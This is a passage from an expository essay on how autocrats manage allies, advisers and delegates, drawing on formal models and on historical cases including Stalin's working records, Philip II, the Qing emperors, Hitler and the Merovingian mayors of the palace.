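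A ruler's allies can't see clearly what he is doing. He might appoint a new police chief as a step towards dictatorship or because the new chief is better at the job. If the allies staged a coup at every suspicious appointment, they would risk their lives over nothing, so they wait for stronger evidence. Some real grabs for power therefore go unpunished, and each one makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

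Another invented example shows how the allies' threat of a coup gradually weakens. An ally receives 40 if the ruler is still sharing power and 10 if he has secretly stopped. A coup brings the ally 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Chance that a coup succeeds | What an ally expects from a coup | How sure he must be that the ruler has grabbed power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50% |
| 40% | 20 | 67% |
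| 30% | 15 | 83% |
| 20% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 5 | No evidence is enough |

At the top of the table, the allies act if there is an even chance that the ruler is cheating them, but by the bottom he can cheat them openly. Svolik calls the ruler a contested autocrat while his allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, and an established autocrat once they can't. A coup or something else removes most rulers before they become established.

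If the model is right, the risk of a coup should fall the longer a ruler has been in office, and long-serving rulers should mostly leave by dying or through events outside the ruling group. But a falling risk would not prove that rulers grow stronger. If some rulers are strong from the start and others weak, coups will remove the weak ones early, and those still in office after ten years will be safer on average even if nobody's power has changed. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of rulers' power over their allies, as well as statistics on coups.

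### Councils and parties as a way to make promises believable

In Svolik's model, the allies would be safer if they could see what the ruler was doing. The ruler would be safer too, because he wouldn't face coups over appointments made in good faith. Boix and Svolik use this in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* to explain why dictators set up parties, councils and legislatures. They report that 80 to 90% of dictatorships had at least one political party between 1950 and 1990.

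In one model, the ruler promises his allies a share of the government's revenue. There is money to share in a good year but none in a crisis, and only the ruler knows which it is. When he tells his allies there is nothing for them, he may be telling the truth or keeping everything for himself. They have to punish him in either case by considering whether to join a rival, because otherwise he would report a crisis every year.

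Honest rulers therefore also fall. If a crisis comes one year in five and a rebellion succeeds 30% of the time, a ruler who always keeps his word still has a 6% chance of losing power each year. A council that regularly reviews revenue and spending removes this risk, since its members can see that the money isn't there. They need to threaten him only if he breaks the agreement or stops showing them the accounts. Sharing power is then worth more to him, so he has less reason to cheat.

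The council works only while its members could bring the ruler down. Suppose governing a country takes 60% of all the power in it. A ruler who has 10% needs allies with another 50%. If two-fifths of them defect and join the powerful people he left out, they can govern without him. A ruler who has 35% needs fewer allies, and four-fifths of them would have to defect. Each ally is then less confident that a rebellion would work and needs a better offer before joining one. Boix and Svolik conclude that a ruler will abandon or ignore the council once the balance of power has shifted far enough in his favour.

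In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Roger Myerson argues that a leader wants a court or council where his supporters meet regularly, even before he wins power, because it makes his promises to them credible. He needs people to fight for him, and they will fight only if they expect him to reward them after he has won. Without such a council, he could safely cheat any one of them once in power. If they meet regularly, the man he cheated can complain in front of the rest, who then conclude that they might be next, so the leader can lose all of them by cheating one.

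Boix and Svolik doubt that such shared expectations matter much. They argue that when a failed rebellion can be fatal, people consider the ruler's strength and what they stand to gain, as well as what they think others will do. The disagreement matters most when the council keeps meeting while its members lose their ability to fight. Myerson's mechanism needs supporters to hear about one another's grievances, but Boix and Svolik would expect the council to become useless even if its members still heard them.

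Their main historical case is the Politburo, the top decision-making committee of the Soviet Communist Party. Its formal rules remained essentially unchanged after the purges of 1936–38, but Joseph Stalin now made decisions with four to eight men he chose himself, often late at night and without minutes. When he was ill or away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, the same men resumed regular meetings, about 40 a year, with fixed membership and agendas. This fits the view that institutions depend on the balance of power better than it fits Myerson's argument, though he could reply that men whom Stalin summoned one by one had no council to complain to.

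Boix and Svolik also compare Mexico before and after 1929. The country had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. After a ruling party was founded in 1929, presidents came to replace one another every six years without violence. Neither case can show that a council or party caused the stability, since leaders may be able to build one only when they are already fairly secure. Boix and Svolik try to address this problem by using data on many countries to test whether legislatures disappeared when outside changes, such as the end of the Cold War, shifted power between rulers and their allies. They report that the results agree with their predictions.

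### The guardianship dilemma

Allies who threaten a coup usually need soldiers. An army strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough for its generals to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. He can reduce this risk by keeping the army weak, but then rebels or a foreign enemy may defeat him. On this view, a ruler is most at risk of a coup when he faces a serious enemy, because he then has to build up the army.

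R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged this conclusion in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015). They argue that a serious threat can make the army more loyal, because a general who wants to rule has to win the coup and then defeat the enemy. If the enemy is strong, power may not be worth having.

This argument holds only if war reduces the expected payoff from a coup by a larger proportion than the payoff from loyalty, as it does when a coup would badly weaken the army. Suppose that a general receives 5 for loyalty and 10 for ruling, and that a coup succeeds 80% of the time. In peacetime he expects 8 from a coup, so he rebels. Now suppose an invader has a 50% chance of defeating any government. If a coup doesn't affect the war, the general expects 4 from a coup and 2.5 from loyalty, so he still rebels. If fighting in the capital during the coup cuts the army's chance of beating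 the invader to 25%, he expects only 2 from a coup and stays loyal.

McMahon and Slantchev attribute the remaining danger to disagreement about the threat. A ruler who thinks the enemy is strong will expect his generals to stay loyal. If the generals know from their own scouts that the enemy is weak, they will find the throne more attractive than he realises. The problem is again one of information, because the ruler hears about the enemy mostly from the generals.

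Their ruler can also get around the loyalty-competence trade-off. In Egorov and Sonin's summary of the model, he appoints the most competent general and then disciplines him by underfunding him. A competent general with too few troops may be safer for the ruler than an incompetent one with plenty. It would be useful to test this with data on both appointments and budgets, because appointments alone would show that the ruler chose competence but not how he controlled the general.

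### How repression can lower the quality of advice

The models above mostly take as given how much a ruler has to lose. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* is about how a ruler's own actions give him more to lose. In its theory of "degenerate autocracy", repression and bad advice reinforce each other.

Whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser. Execution removes a rival and may bring a period without challengers, but it also gives the winner a reputation for killing. If he later falls, the next ruler will expect him to kill if he returns to power, and so has a reason to kill him first. A ruler who has repressed in the past gains nothing from mercy, because his reputation is already ruined, so he goes on executing rivals. Because losing office now means death, he values loyalty over competence.

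A country can always get stuck in this pattern, because a ruler who expects the next one to execute him whatever he does gains nothing by sparing a rival. Under some conditions, a more peaceful pattern is possible, in which losers survive and sometimes return to power. Egorov and Sonin point to Mexico again, where 17 of the 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once. They also find, surprisingly, that mercy is possible under a wider range of conditions when execution is a worse fate for the loser, because a ruler then has more to fear from a reputation that would get him killed.

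The vizier example can show why a frightened ruler wants a less able adviser. Suppose again that 40 crises out of 100 are dangerous, and that the vizier gains 5 by staying loyal and loses 10 if a betrayal fails. This time the enemy offers 10 in half the crises and 4 in the other half.

- A vizier who is always right takes the offer of 10 whenever the plot will succeed. The ruler falls in 20 crises and takes precautions in the 20 where the vizier warns him.
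- A vizier who is right 80% of the time stays loyal throughout. He misses 8 dangerous plots and raises 12 false alarms, so the ruler falls in 8 crises and takes precautions in 44.

If losing office means a comfortable exile, which the ruler regards as 1.5 times as bad as taking one set of precautions, he does better with the abler vizier. Measured in sets of precautions, his total losses over 100 crises are 50 with the abler vizier and 56 with the less able one. If losing office means execution, which he regards as 5 times as bad as taking one set of precautions, the totals are 120 and 84, and he prefers the less able vizier.

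Egorov and Sonin write that a ruler with a bad reputation ends up more likely to make a fatal mistake, but in this example the frightened ruler falls in 8 crises instead of 20. The direction of this result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. In their equations, the ruler chooses his vizier by weighing the risk of losing power against the cost of precautions, so a ruler who is more afraid of losing power will never pick a vizier who makes him more likely to lose it in the same crisis. The honest advice he gets is worse, however, so he misses real dangers that an able and loyal vizier would have spotted and takes precautions against imaginary ones.

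To explain disasters like the invasion of Ukraine, Egorov and Sonin therefore add an argument that they don't model formally. A vizier chosen for his loyalty also advises the ruler on matters where nobody is tempting him to betray anyone. On those matters an able adviser would have been both honest and right, so the ruler gets bad advice without being any safer. This seems quite plausible for a foreign war. Egorov and Sonin say that Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards and ignored expert advice that didn't support the invasion. A ruler could limit the damage by keeping loyal mediocrities in the security services and able people in the foreign ministry, if he could keep the two kinds of work separate.

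Egorov and Sonin's historical examples are decisions that turned out badly, such as Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, so they can't show how often repressive rulers with weak advisers decide well. Egorov and Sonin also discuss an apparent exception, Francisco Franco of Spain, who appointed able economic reformers in 1957–59, nearly two decades into his rule. They say repression in Spain had fallen sharply beforehand, as their theory requires.

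The theory predicts that policy should get worse towards the end of a ruler's tenure, and Egorov and Sonin cite earlier cross-country work that found this. However, an ageing ruler who has stopped listening would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare appointments before and after a ruler represses his rivals. If the theory is right, the quality of new appointees should drop after the repression, however long he has been in power, and data on purges can partly test this. Nobody can observe what a plotter offered a vizier who stayed loyal, so the temptation at the centre of these models will probably remain an assumption.

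## Stalin's working records: how one overloaded ruler divided his attention

Joseph Stalin dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in March 1953 and left unusually full records of how he spent his time. Historians have been able to study them since the Soviet archives began to open in the early 1990s.

The Politburo's protocols, one set of these records, list who attended, what was on the agenda and what the members decided, as Rees explains in *Leaders and Their Institutions*. They aren't transcripts, so they don't show who argued for what or how anyone voted. Decisions on foreign affairs, defence and internal security mostly went into separate secret files.

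Stalin's secretaries also kept a register of visitors to his Kremlin office, noting each person's name and the times they entered and left. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, counted about 30,000 entries for some 2,800 people between 1930 and 1953. Rees gives more than 7,000 people from 1924 onwards, and six extra years seem too few to explain the difference. The register doesn't record what anyone said, and it omits telephone calls, dinners at Stalin's dacha and the hours he spent reading alone, so he may have worked on days with no entries.

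Finally, Stalin exchanged letters with his deputies during his long summer holidays between 1930 and 1936, mainly with Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the government from December 1930, and Lazar Kaganovich, who ran the party's business while Stalin was away. In busy periods Stalin and Kaganovich sent each other three or four long telegrams a day. Stalin explains his decisions in these letters, but they cover only the months he was out of Moscow, and from 1936 he increasingly used the telephone instead.

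### Under eight minutes per decision

The Politburo tried to run the whole economy as well as the state. Kaganovich told a party congress in 1934 that it provided "operational leadership" for every branch of socialist construction, as Siegelbaum notes in *All Stalin's Men*. According to Wheatcroft's counts, 1,866 decisions went out in the Politburo's name in 1924, and its members settled 1,284 of them at 76 meetings. In 1934 there were 3,945 decisions but only 18 meetings, which settled 309. Members approved another 3,527 by polling, and 100 came out of informal meetings. (These figures add up to nine fewer than Wheatcroft's total.)

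Polling meant that Politburo members approved a draft in writing or by telephone without meeting. Gregory (2008) describes an example in *Lenin's Brain and Other Tales from the Secret Soviet Archives*. On 5 March 1940 Lavrenty Beria, head of the NKVD, the secret police, proposed shooting Polish prisoners. Stalin signed at the top of the proposal, and three other Politburo members added their signatures. Notes in the margin record that two more agreed by telephone. The NKVD then shot about 22,000 people. Gregory believes that Stalin and Beria had already agreed on this privately, and that Stalin collected the signatures to implicate his colleagues. Because the protocols still record it as a Politburo decision, counting polled decisions shows how much business there was but not who decided it.

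Formal Politburo meetings grew too large for much discussion. Average attendance rose from 9 in 1922 to 69 in 1933, and a meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda. By then, according to Wheatcroft, the Politburo mostly either approved drafts prepared by others or sent them back for rewriting. The real discussion took place in smaller groups, many of them in Stalin's office.

The table combines Wheatcroft's figures for selected years. Its last column divides the hours of office meetings by the number of decisions.

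| Year | Days with visitors | Hours of office meetings | Decisions in the Politburo's name | Office minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 167 | 407 | 3,878 | 6.3 |
| 1934 | 140 | 501 | 3,945 | 7.6 |
| 1937 | 241 | 828 | 3,425 | 14.5 |
| 1942 | 231 | 1,009 | 1,211 | 50.0 |
| 1948 | 125 | 311 | 1,137 | 16.4 |
| 1952 | 37 | 73 | 1,785 | 2.5 |

In 1934 Stalin had under eight minutes of office time for each decision, slightly less than the ten minutes in the hypothetical case at the start. The 1942 figure of 50 minutes per decision is misleading because a separate State Defence Committee had taken over much of the Politburo's work.

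These averages don't measure how long Stalin spent on any particular decision, since he also worked outside his office and ignored many matters. Davies and Harris report in *Joseph Stalin* that the historian J. Arch Getty found the Politburo took 89% of its decisions without him during his holiday months in the mid-1930s. If that had been true throughout 1934, he would have taken part in only about 430 decisions and had more than an hour of office time for each. He was presumably more involved when he was in Moscow, so the office time he had for each decision he took part in was probably less than that but more than the averages above.

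Stalin divided his attention unevenly. Davies and Harris cite research showing that he managed grain collection in detail but took relatively little interest in livestock. According to Rees, he left most details of the Second Five-Year Plan to Molotov and the head of the planning agency.

### The missing 1,200 hours

Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, says that Stalin spent some 1,700 hours in private meetings in 1934, compared with Wheatcroft's figure of 501. The difference is important because the higher figure would allow about 26 minutes per decision.

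Gregory's figure of 1,700 hours is hard to believe as a measure of Stalin's own time. Stalin received visitors on 140 days in 1934, so he would have had to spend more than twelve hours in meetings on each of those days.

The most likely explanation is that Gregory's figure adds up the hours of individual visitors, so that a one-hour meeting with four people counts as four hours. Gregory cites an appendix by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, which Wheatcroft describes as listing the number and duration of visits. Adding up visitors' hours from Wheatcroft's own figures gives a similar total. In 1934 Molotov attended 68% of the meeting time, Kaganovich 67%, Andrei Zhdanov 56%, and so on down to 16% for the eighth most frequent visitor. The eight shares add up to 344%, and 344% of 501 hours is about 1,720. This is very close to Gregory's number, but it doesn't prove how he arrived at it.

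### The dictator's curse

Because Stalin could decide everything, his closest colleagues had reason to decide as little as possible, a problem Gregory calls the "dictator's curse". A deputy could be blamed if his own decision went wrong, so it was much safer to ask Stalin.

According to Gregory, virtually every message from Kaganovich set out options and asked for Stalin's opinion. Stalin's replies covered executions and foreign policy, but also the number of lanes on a bridge, the depth of a canal and the gift of a Ford car to an official. His colleagues even asked him to check poems for ideological errors.

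On 13 September 1933 Stalin lost his temper and refused to read some drafts about educational establishments, complaining, "The paperwork you are throwing at me is piling up to my chest." He told his colleagues to decide for themselves, and soon. When he learned a few weeks later that the Politburo had distributed tractors against his instructions, he wrote to Kaganovich, "I insist on my opinion!"

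The two incidents differ slightly, since Stalin had given an instruction about the tractors. But a deputy could reasonably conclude that asking was safer. Suppose he faces 100 questions and expects Stalin to object to five of his answers, without knowing which five. If each objection causes him as much trouble as writing 50 letters, deciding everything himself is as much trouble as writing 250 letters, while asking about everything means writing only 100. He therefore asks about everything, and Stalin has to read 95 letters he didn't need to see. A ruler who cared only about grain and foreign currency could avoid most of this, because his deputies would know which questions to settle themselves. Stalin's deputies found that harder to judge because he also took an interest in bridges and cars.

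Stalin could have reduced the number of questions by laying down general rules, but Gregory was surprised by how few he found. Each round of planning began with new guidelines, superiors could change any plan at any time, and ministries had no charters setting out what they could decide. Gregory thought officials at every level avoided rules because allocating goods such as cars or steel by rule would have left them no favours to grant.

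The letters probably exaggerate the problem, because Kaganovich wrote to Stalin mostly about matters he wanted Stalin to settle. Getty's 89% suggests that the deputies decided a great deal without Stalin, though they could handle thousands of routine matters and still send him more than he could read. They weren't necessarily using their own judgement when they made these decisions, since Rees says that even the most powerful deputies tried to anticipate Stalin's wishes.

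Delegating work from Stalin to the Politburo only moved the shortage of time down one level, because his deputies were overloaded too. On 30 August 1931 Kaganovich attended a Politburo meeting on foreign trade, the purchase of an oil tanker and state supplies of potatoes, vegetables, beef and chicken. The next day he dealt with a shortage of railway sleepers, arranged a transfer of tractors subject to Stalin's approval, and oversaw a schedule for shipping grain from 34 regions. The following summer the head of the planning agency, Valerian Kuibyshev, asked for six weeks' sick leave and then for a job he could manage.

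### How trusted men became advocates for their ministries

Stalin tried to control the economy by putting trusted colleagues in charge of it. Gregory found that once they were responsible for a ministry, they began to fight for its interests. Kaganovich recalled in old age that he and Molotov had got on well when both worked for the party's Central Committee. After Molotov became head of the government and Kaganovich transport minister, they argued because Kaganovich wanted more rails and investment and Molotov backed the planners who refused.

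Stalin constantly complained about his ministers and their ministries. He accused Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, of making the working class pay for his own inadequacy by spending the country's foreign currency. He asked why Anastas Mikoyan, the trade minister, trusted his ministry with a grain reserve more than he trusted the government. In September 1931 he warned Kaganovich that the ministries were turning the Politburo into a rubber stamp for their own resolutions.

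Replacing these men would not have solved the agency problem, because it came more from the job than from the person doing it. A minister had to meet his ministry's targets, so he wanted more materials, more money and an easier plan, and much of the burden fell on other ministries. Any successor would have wanted the same things.

The ministries also knew far more than Stalin did. In Gregory's account, the only important figures the leadership consistently set were the amount of grain to collect and the investment budget in roubles. Nobody seemed to know how much construction the roubles paid for, and many projects lacked the required cost estimates. When planners or the state bank asked about costs, the ministries accused them of sabotaging vital projects. Even the defence ministry couldn't examine the costs of the factories that supplied it.

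According to Rees, Stalin's government split up ministries to make them easier to control, and the number of industrial ministries rose from one in 1932 to 22 by 1941. But every new ministry gave the centre another set of disputes to settle. Stalin also invited factory directors, military commanders and inventors to his office, which gave him information that hadn't passed through a minister, though he only had time to see so many people.

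The ministers' quarrels may have helped Stalin by making him the referee. Makarova (2026), in *"Inner Circle" of J. V. Stalin*, says that he stirred them up to divide his colleagues. Davies and Harris are more doubtful, since his persistent frustration suggests that he didn't see the quarrels as a strength. His letters support their view, at least for 1931, when he told Kaganovich he feared that disputes among Ordzhonikidze, Molotov and Kuibyshev might split the leadership.

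Gregory warns against taking Stalin's letters as proof that he always put the whole state's interests first. In 1931–32 Stalin angrily ordered Mikoyan to send grain to Georgia, which was Stalin's native region and a base of his support. Elsewhere he treated people who claimed to be hungry as counter-revolutionaries.

### The terror of 1937–38

In 1937 and 1938 the NKVD under Nikolai Yezhov carried out the Great Terror. According to the foreword to *Lenin's Brain*, the Soviet state executed or imprisoned more than a million of its own citizens. The victims included many of the people through whom Stalin governed. Rees refers to the destruction of most of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

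Those closest to Stalin were safer. Gregory (2004), in *The Political Economy of Stalinism*, writes that only four of an original team of more than twenty survived the purges, but this depends on whom he counts. In February 1932 the Politburo had 13 full and candidate members, including Stalin. Two died before the terror, Ordzhonikidze killed himself, two were executed, and one lost his power. The other seven, including Kaganovich and Mikoyan, remained. If Stalin mainly wanted to remove ministers who lobbied for their ministries, he spared some of the most prominent ones.

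The terror makes more sense as a purge of delegates one or two levels further down. Party and state officials who had worked together for years had formed networks that could protect their members and control what information reached Moscow. Makarova says the leadership regularly moved officials around to prevent this, but that reshuffles alone could not break up the networks. Her article relies largely on memoirs and secondary works, so this interpretation is plausible rather than established. Davies and Harris also think Stalin's failure to contain the self-interest of institutions contributed to his insecurity.

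However, the aim of breaking up networks of governors doesn't explain why most of the victims were arrested. Makarova reports 383 lists, with about 44,000 names, on which Politburo members approved repression. Stalin signed 362 and Molotov 373. Even if everyone listed was an official, they would make up fewer than one in twenty of the more than a million victims. The NKVD also targeted former kulaks, the better-off peasants, and ethnic minorities such as Poles, Germans and Koreans.

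Fear of war explains these wider arrests better. Gregory says Stalin thought the minorities might help an invader, and Davies and Harris cite research on his long-standing fears for the Soviet borderlands. This explanation is compatible with a purge of officials, because a disloyal governor is more dangerous during an invasion.

Another view is that Stalin wanted to free himself from colleagues who could still restrain him, but Gregory says the Politburo had become largely consultative by 1936, so little restraint remained at the very top. Getty argued in 1985 that the political system was chaotic and that Stalin often reacted to crises and pressures from below. Gregory finds little archival evidence that pressure groups decided Stalin's major actions.

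Stalin may also have believed in conspiracies that didn't exist. Rees found that the leaders wrote about spies and wreckers in private just as they did in public. This suggests that the accusations were more than a cynical pretext, although men who feared each other might have kept up a pretence in their letters too. If Stalin did believe in such conspiracies, he would have been especially quick to mistake an ordinary network of officials protecting each other for one.

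The purge took up a great deal of Stalin's time. His office meetings rose from 343 hours in 1936 to 828 in 1937, when he took no holiday. Yezhov was present for 544 of those 828 hours, about two-thirds, which was more than anyone except Molotov. The office register doesn't record what they discussed, but the increase fits the idea that Stalin supervised the terror closely.

The terror also made Stalin dependent on Yezhov, whose NKVD collected the evidence against everybody else. Wheatcroft argues that the other leaders eventually persuaded Stalin to drop Yezhov. He was arrested in April 1939. The new ministers faced much the same pressures as the men they had replaced.

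### War and the smaller circle afterwards

Stalin spent 1,009 hours in office meetings in 1942, more than in any other year. He relied heavily on a few men with large responsibilities. Georgy Malenkov was present for 74% of that time, Molotov for 71% and Beria for 53%. Malenkov and Beria did not become full members of the Politburo until 1946, so formal rank was a poor guide to who had access to Stalin. On Wheatcroft's measure, military men's share of participation also rose, from 12% in 1937 to 41% in 1944.

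*Stalin's War Cabinet* (Khlevniuk, 2018) describes a relative "normalisation" of the dictatorship during the war, based on signs such as the delegation of authority and Stalin's loyalty to his top associates. Stalin therefore seems to have both worked more and delegated more, which was possible because the war created many more decisions. The war may also have made delegates easier to judge, since a general can't hide a retreat of a hundred kilometres for long, while a ministry could conceal its costs for years.

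After the war, the ageing Stalin cut back his work sharply. He was on holiday for 154 days in 1951, and his office meetings fell to 94 hours that year and 73 in 1952. Some of this business probably moved to his dacha, which the office register doesn't cover. Yet 3,214 decisions went out in the Politburo's name in 1951, none of them settled at a formal session. His office meetings that year averaged less than two minutes per decision, so other people must have done most of the work.

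Stalin also increasingly met the same people as a group. On average, about 1.6 of his eight most frequent visitors were in the room at once in 1931, 3.4 in 1934 and 5.9 in 1951, calculated by adding up their attendance. In 1951 Malenkov was present for 97% of the meeting time, Beria for 94% and Molotov for 92%. A ruler who sees his chief delegates together can't easily check one man's story before the others have heard it.

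In *Cold Peace* (2004), Yoram Gorlizki and Khlevniuk describe the post-war system as "neo-patrimonial". Stalin kept personal control of politics and the ruling group, while the Council of Ministers, the government's main body, ran much of the economy through regular committees. This was one way to cope with limited attention, because he could stay out of routine business and still intervene whenever he liked.

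### Was it a team?

Molotov was present for about 77% of all the hours in the register, and Malenkov, Kliment Voroshilov and Kaganovich were each present for about a third. Wheatcroft concludes that for most of his career Stalin was the dominant member of a group that worked together, rather than a lone dictator. He calls this group "Team-Stalin" and says it gave way to a "degenerate tyranny" in Stalin's last years.

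He supports this by citing Boris Bazhanov, a former secretary of Stalin's who defected in 1928. Bazhanov said that Stalin let everyone else finish speaking and then proposed whatever the majority was already moving towards. Wheatcroft adds that Stalin's surviving colleagues had good reason to say later that he had shut them out, because it made them look less responsible for his crimes.

Wheatcroft is probably right to distrust the survivors, but attendance is weak evidence of influence. Malenkov's attendance was 97% in 1951, when by Wheatcroft's own account Stalin had stopped being collegial. If Stalin could be a tyrant then with Malenkov almost always present, Molotov's 87% attendance in 1937 can't show that he was a partner. Bazhanov's testimony covers only the 1920s, when Stalin still had rivals to defeat.

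Other historians emphasize Stalin's personal power more. Khlevniuk (2008), in *Master of the House*, examines how the Politburo's collective leadership weakened as Stalin established his dictatorship. According to Gregory, Politburo members were calling him the "master of the house" by 1936. Getty, by contrast, compares Stalin to a prime minister who dominated his cabinet. According to Davies and Harris, he thinks formal meetings became rarer because there was too much business to discuss in them. His explanation fits the rising number of decisions up to 1934, but not the war years, when Politburo decisions and formal meetings both fell.

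These historians agree on quite a lot. Even Khlevniuk, who stresses how powerful Stalin was, accepts that he could not act alone or decide every policy question, and Getty accepts that Stalin prevailed wherever he took an interest. Whether his colleagues could ever stop him is less clear. Gregory thinks the Politburo could still rein him in during the early 1930s, while Rees says it never checked or thwarted him. The protocols can't settle this, because they record no votes, and colleagues who expected to lose would have had little reason to object.

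By the end of his life, Stalin relied on Malenkov, Beria, Nikolai Bulganin and some of the old team to run the country during his long absences, and Wheatcroft thinks he increasingly resented this dependence. In October 1952 he replaced the Politburo with a larger Presidium and began bringing in younger people, which threatened all his senior colleagues. He died five months later, before he could finish replacing the men he depended on.

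## Histories of other rulers and the people they relied on

Philip II, king of Spain from 1556 to 1598, insisted on reading everything, whereas Stalin complained about having to. Engelsberg Ideas' *An early modern guide to information overload* says that up to 16,000 petitions reached Philip's desk in a single year, and quotes him calling his papers "these devils". At ten minutes each, that many petitions would have taken more than seven hours a day, every day of the year, not counting dispatches about wars.

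The historian Geoffrey Parker, who has written several books about how Philip governed, describes a crisis caused by information overload, according to Reviews in History. StrategyPage's review of *Imprudent King* says Parker found Philip intelligent and able, but unable to delegate, obsessed with detail and unwilling to compromise. Herald Scotland quotes a complaint from 1584 that Philip spent so much time on petty details that he had none left for what mattered most.

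Philip had his delegates carry out decisions but made the decisions himself, so they often had to wait. In the 1570s the viceroy of Naples feared a Turkish invasion and asked permission to raise troops. The answer took ten months, according to Felix (2011), a student newspaper at Imperial College London. The viceroy supposedly joked that he hoped death would come from Spain, because then it would never arrive. The story is second-hand, but if the figure is right, most of the ten months went on deciding, because couriers travelled between Spain and Naples in weeks. The Council of Italy, which received the request, may have caused some of that delay.

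A viceroy who hears nothing for ten months must either wait or act without permission. Officials in Spanish America used the formula "I obey but do not comply" to accept the king's authority while suspending his order. Philip's refusal to delegate probably gave some distant officials more freedom, because he couldn't keep up with them.

The harm this did to Spain is harder to judge. In a review, AFIO, an association of former American intelligence officers, treats Philip's defeats as a warning that plentiful information does not guarantee success. But Parker also blames Philip's refusal to compromise and the size of his empire. A king who delegated well but refused to make concessions in the Netherlands might still have lost there.

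### Secret letters to the Qing emperors

From the late seventeenth century, the emperors of China's Qing dynasty (1644–1912) tried to get better information by letting selected officials, mostly senior men in the provinces, write to them in secret. Routine reports still passed through the ministries. An official sent his secret report to the palace under seal, and the emperor wrote comments on it in red ink and returned it. This bypassed the intermediaries who might have softened the news, but the emperor still depended on what the official chose to tell him.

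A panic in 1768 exposed the weakness of this system. *Soulstealers* (Kuhn 1990) recounts how people feared that sorcerers were stealing men's souls by cutting off the ends of their queues, the braids that the dynasty made them wear. Most governors at first paid little attention to the stories, according to Kladensky, but the Qianlong emperor took them very seriously. China Books Review (2024) says that he feared sedition and made himself "detective-in-chief", and that the affair shook his confidence in his officials.

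The emperor wrote to the provinces demanding arrests. The governor of Shandong sent him confessions, and the emperor cited them to governors who had found nothing. Governors who reported no sorcerers now appeared to be hiding them, so officials tortured beggars and wandering monks until they confessed. The China Project's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (2020) calls the affair a hoax that led to much torture and death. When senior ministers questioned the prisoners again, the confessions proved unreliable. The emperor ended the hunt that autumn and demoted the Shandong governor, who had denied using torture.

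The emperor had given up information, and his governors had avoided blame for problems he never heard about. They had reason to report nothing before he intervened and to report sorcerers afterwards, so he couldn't learn from their reports whether there were any. Like the other governor's harvest figures, these reports depended on what the ruler rewarded.

The China Project's *What an 18th-century sorcery scare tells us about imperial China* explains Kuhn's view that the campaign against sorcery gave the emperor a chance to make provincial chiefs crack down on local officials. Lin, reviewing the Chinese translation, says Kuhn wanted to know how a bureaucracy tries to control a ruler by managing his communications, and how the ruler tries to escape that control. The emperor may have both believed in the sorcery plot and found it useful. It is hard to tell from his letters to the governors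 whether his belief or the plot's usefulness mattered more, because he was writing partly to frighten them.

### Hitler and the people who guessed his wishes

Adolf Hitler avoided paperwork. *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993) quotes a former adjutant who remembered him appearing shortly before lunch, reading quickly through some press cuttings and watching films after dinner. The adjutant had sometimes got decisions on important matters without Hitler asking to see the files. Hans Lammers, who ran the Reich Chancellery, was the ministers' only link to him. On 21 October 1938 Lammers begged for an audience because he had been unable to report in detail since 4 September.

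Other people therefore had to work out what Hitler wanted. In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, said in a speech that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended from above, and that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Willikens said that those who did this well would one day see their work suddenly become law.

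Kershaw uses the phrase "working towards the Führer" to explain how the Nazi regime became steadily more extreme. Hitler set a broad aim, his subordinates competed to carry it out, and he approved the results or let them stand. After Germany annexed western Poland, he told his regional chiefs there only that he wanted their territories completely German within ten years. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, then raced to report success first. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. When others thought Hitler should decide, Greiser, who had already recommended killing 100,000 Jews, replied that there was no need to ask again because Hitler had told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

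Hitler let his subordinates decide how to turn his aims into policy. They chose projects that they thought would suit him, because doing so earned them promotion, wealth and permission to do things that no German government before 1933 would have allowed. He could therefore influence them without giving orders. The minister in Aghion and Tirole's model instead uses his freedom to choose projects that suit himself.

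Historians have long disagreed about whether Hitler was a weak or a strong dictator. Hans Mommsen called him weak, while others thought he set his subordinates against each other on purpose. Kershaw finds no deliberate policy of divide and rule. He argues that Hitler kept out of quarrels partly because backing the loser would have damaged his image of infallibility. But he also finds it hard to see who could have restrained Hitler after February 1938.

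Accounts differ on how Hitler decided on the Night of the Long Knives, the 1934 purge of the Nazi stormtroopers' leaders. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the London Review of Books, cites it as an example of Hitler making a rapid and fateful choice. Kershaw says Hitler agreed to it late and reluctantly, after Heinrich Himmler and Hermann Göring had prepared the way.

Some of the disagreement is about what "weak" means. Hitler was bad at running a government, but nobody could refuse him. To show that he was weak in the more important sense, historians would need cases in which subordinates knew what he wanted and successfully defied him. The race between Forster and Greiser comes closest, since Hitler allegedly did not want them to compete in brutality, but their race still served his main aim.

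Kershaw's idea is also so broad that it is hard to test. He applies it to doctors who nominated patients for killing, and "in a way" even to people who denounced their neighbours to settle scores. It fits military matters less well, because from the middle of the war Hitler intervened directly at daily conferences.

### Officials who became kings

Hitler's subordinates competed for his favour and left him in power until his suicide. The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, lost their throne to a servant, the mayor of the palace. Mayors originally managed the royal household, but during the seventh century they came to control royal lands and appointments and to lead armies.

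The Merovingian kings had handed the mayors of the palace the job of carrying out royal decisions and then control of armed force, and the mayors gained the means to reward followers. Aghion and Tirole suggest that one test of real authority is whom people court for favours, and by that test the mayors were in charge generations before they took the crown. The mayor Grimoald put his own son on the throne in the 650s, but the takeover failed. Charles Martel was powerful enough to leave the throne empty from 737 until his death in 741, but he never took the title of king. His son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian, Childeric III, in 751 and sent him to a monastery. The pope's approval helped to make up for Pippin's lack of royal blood.

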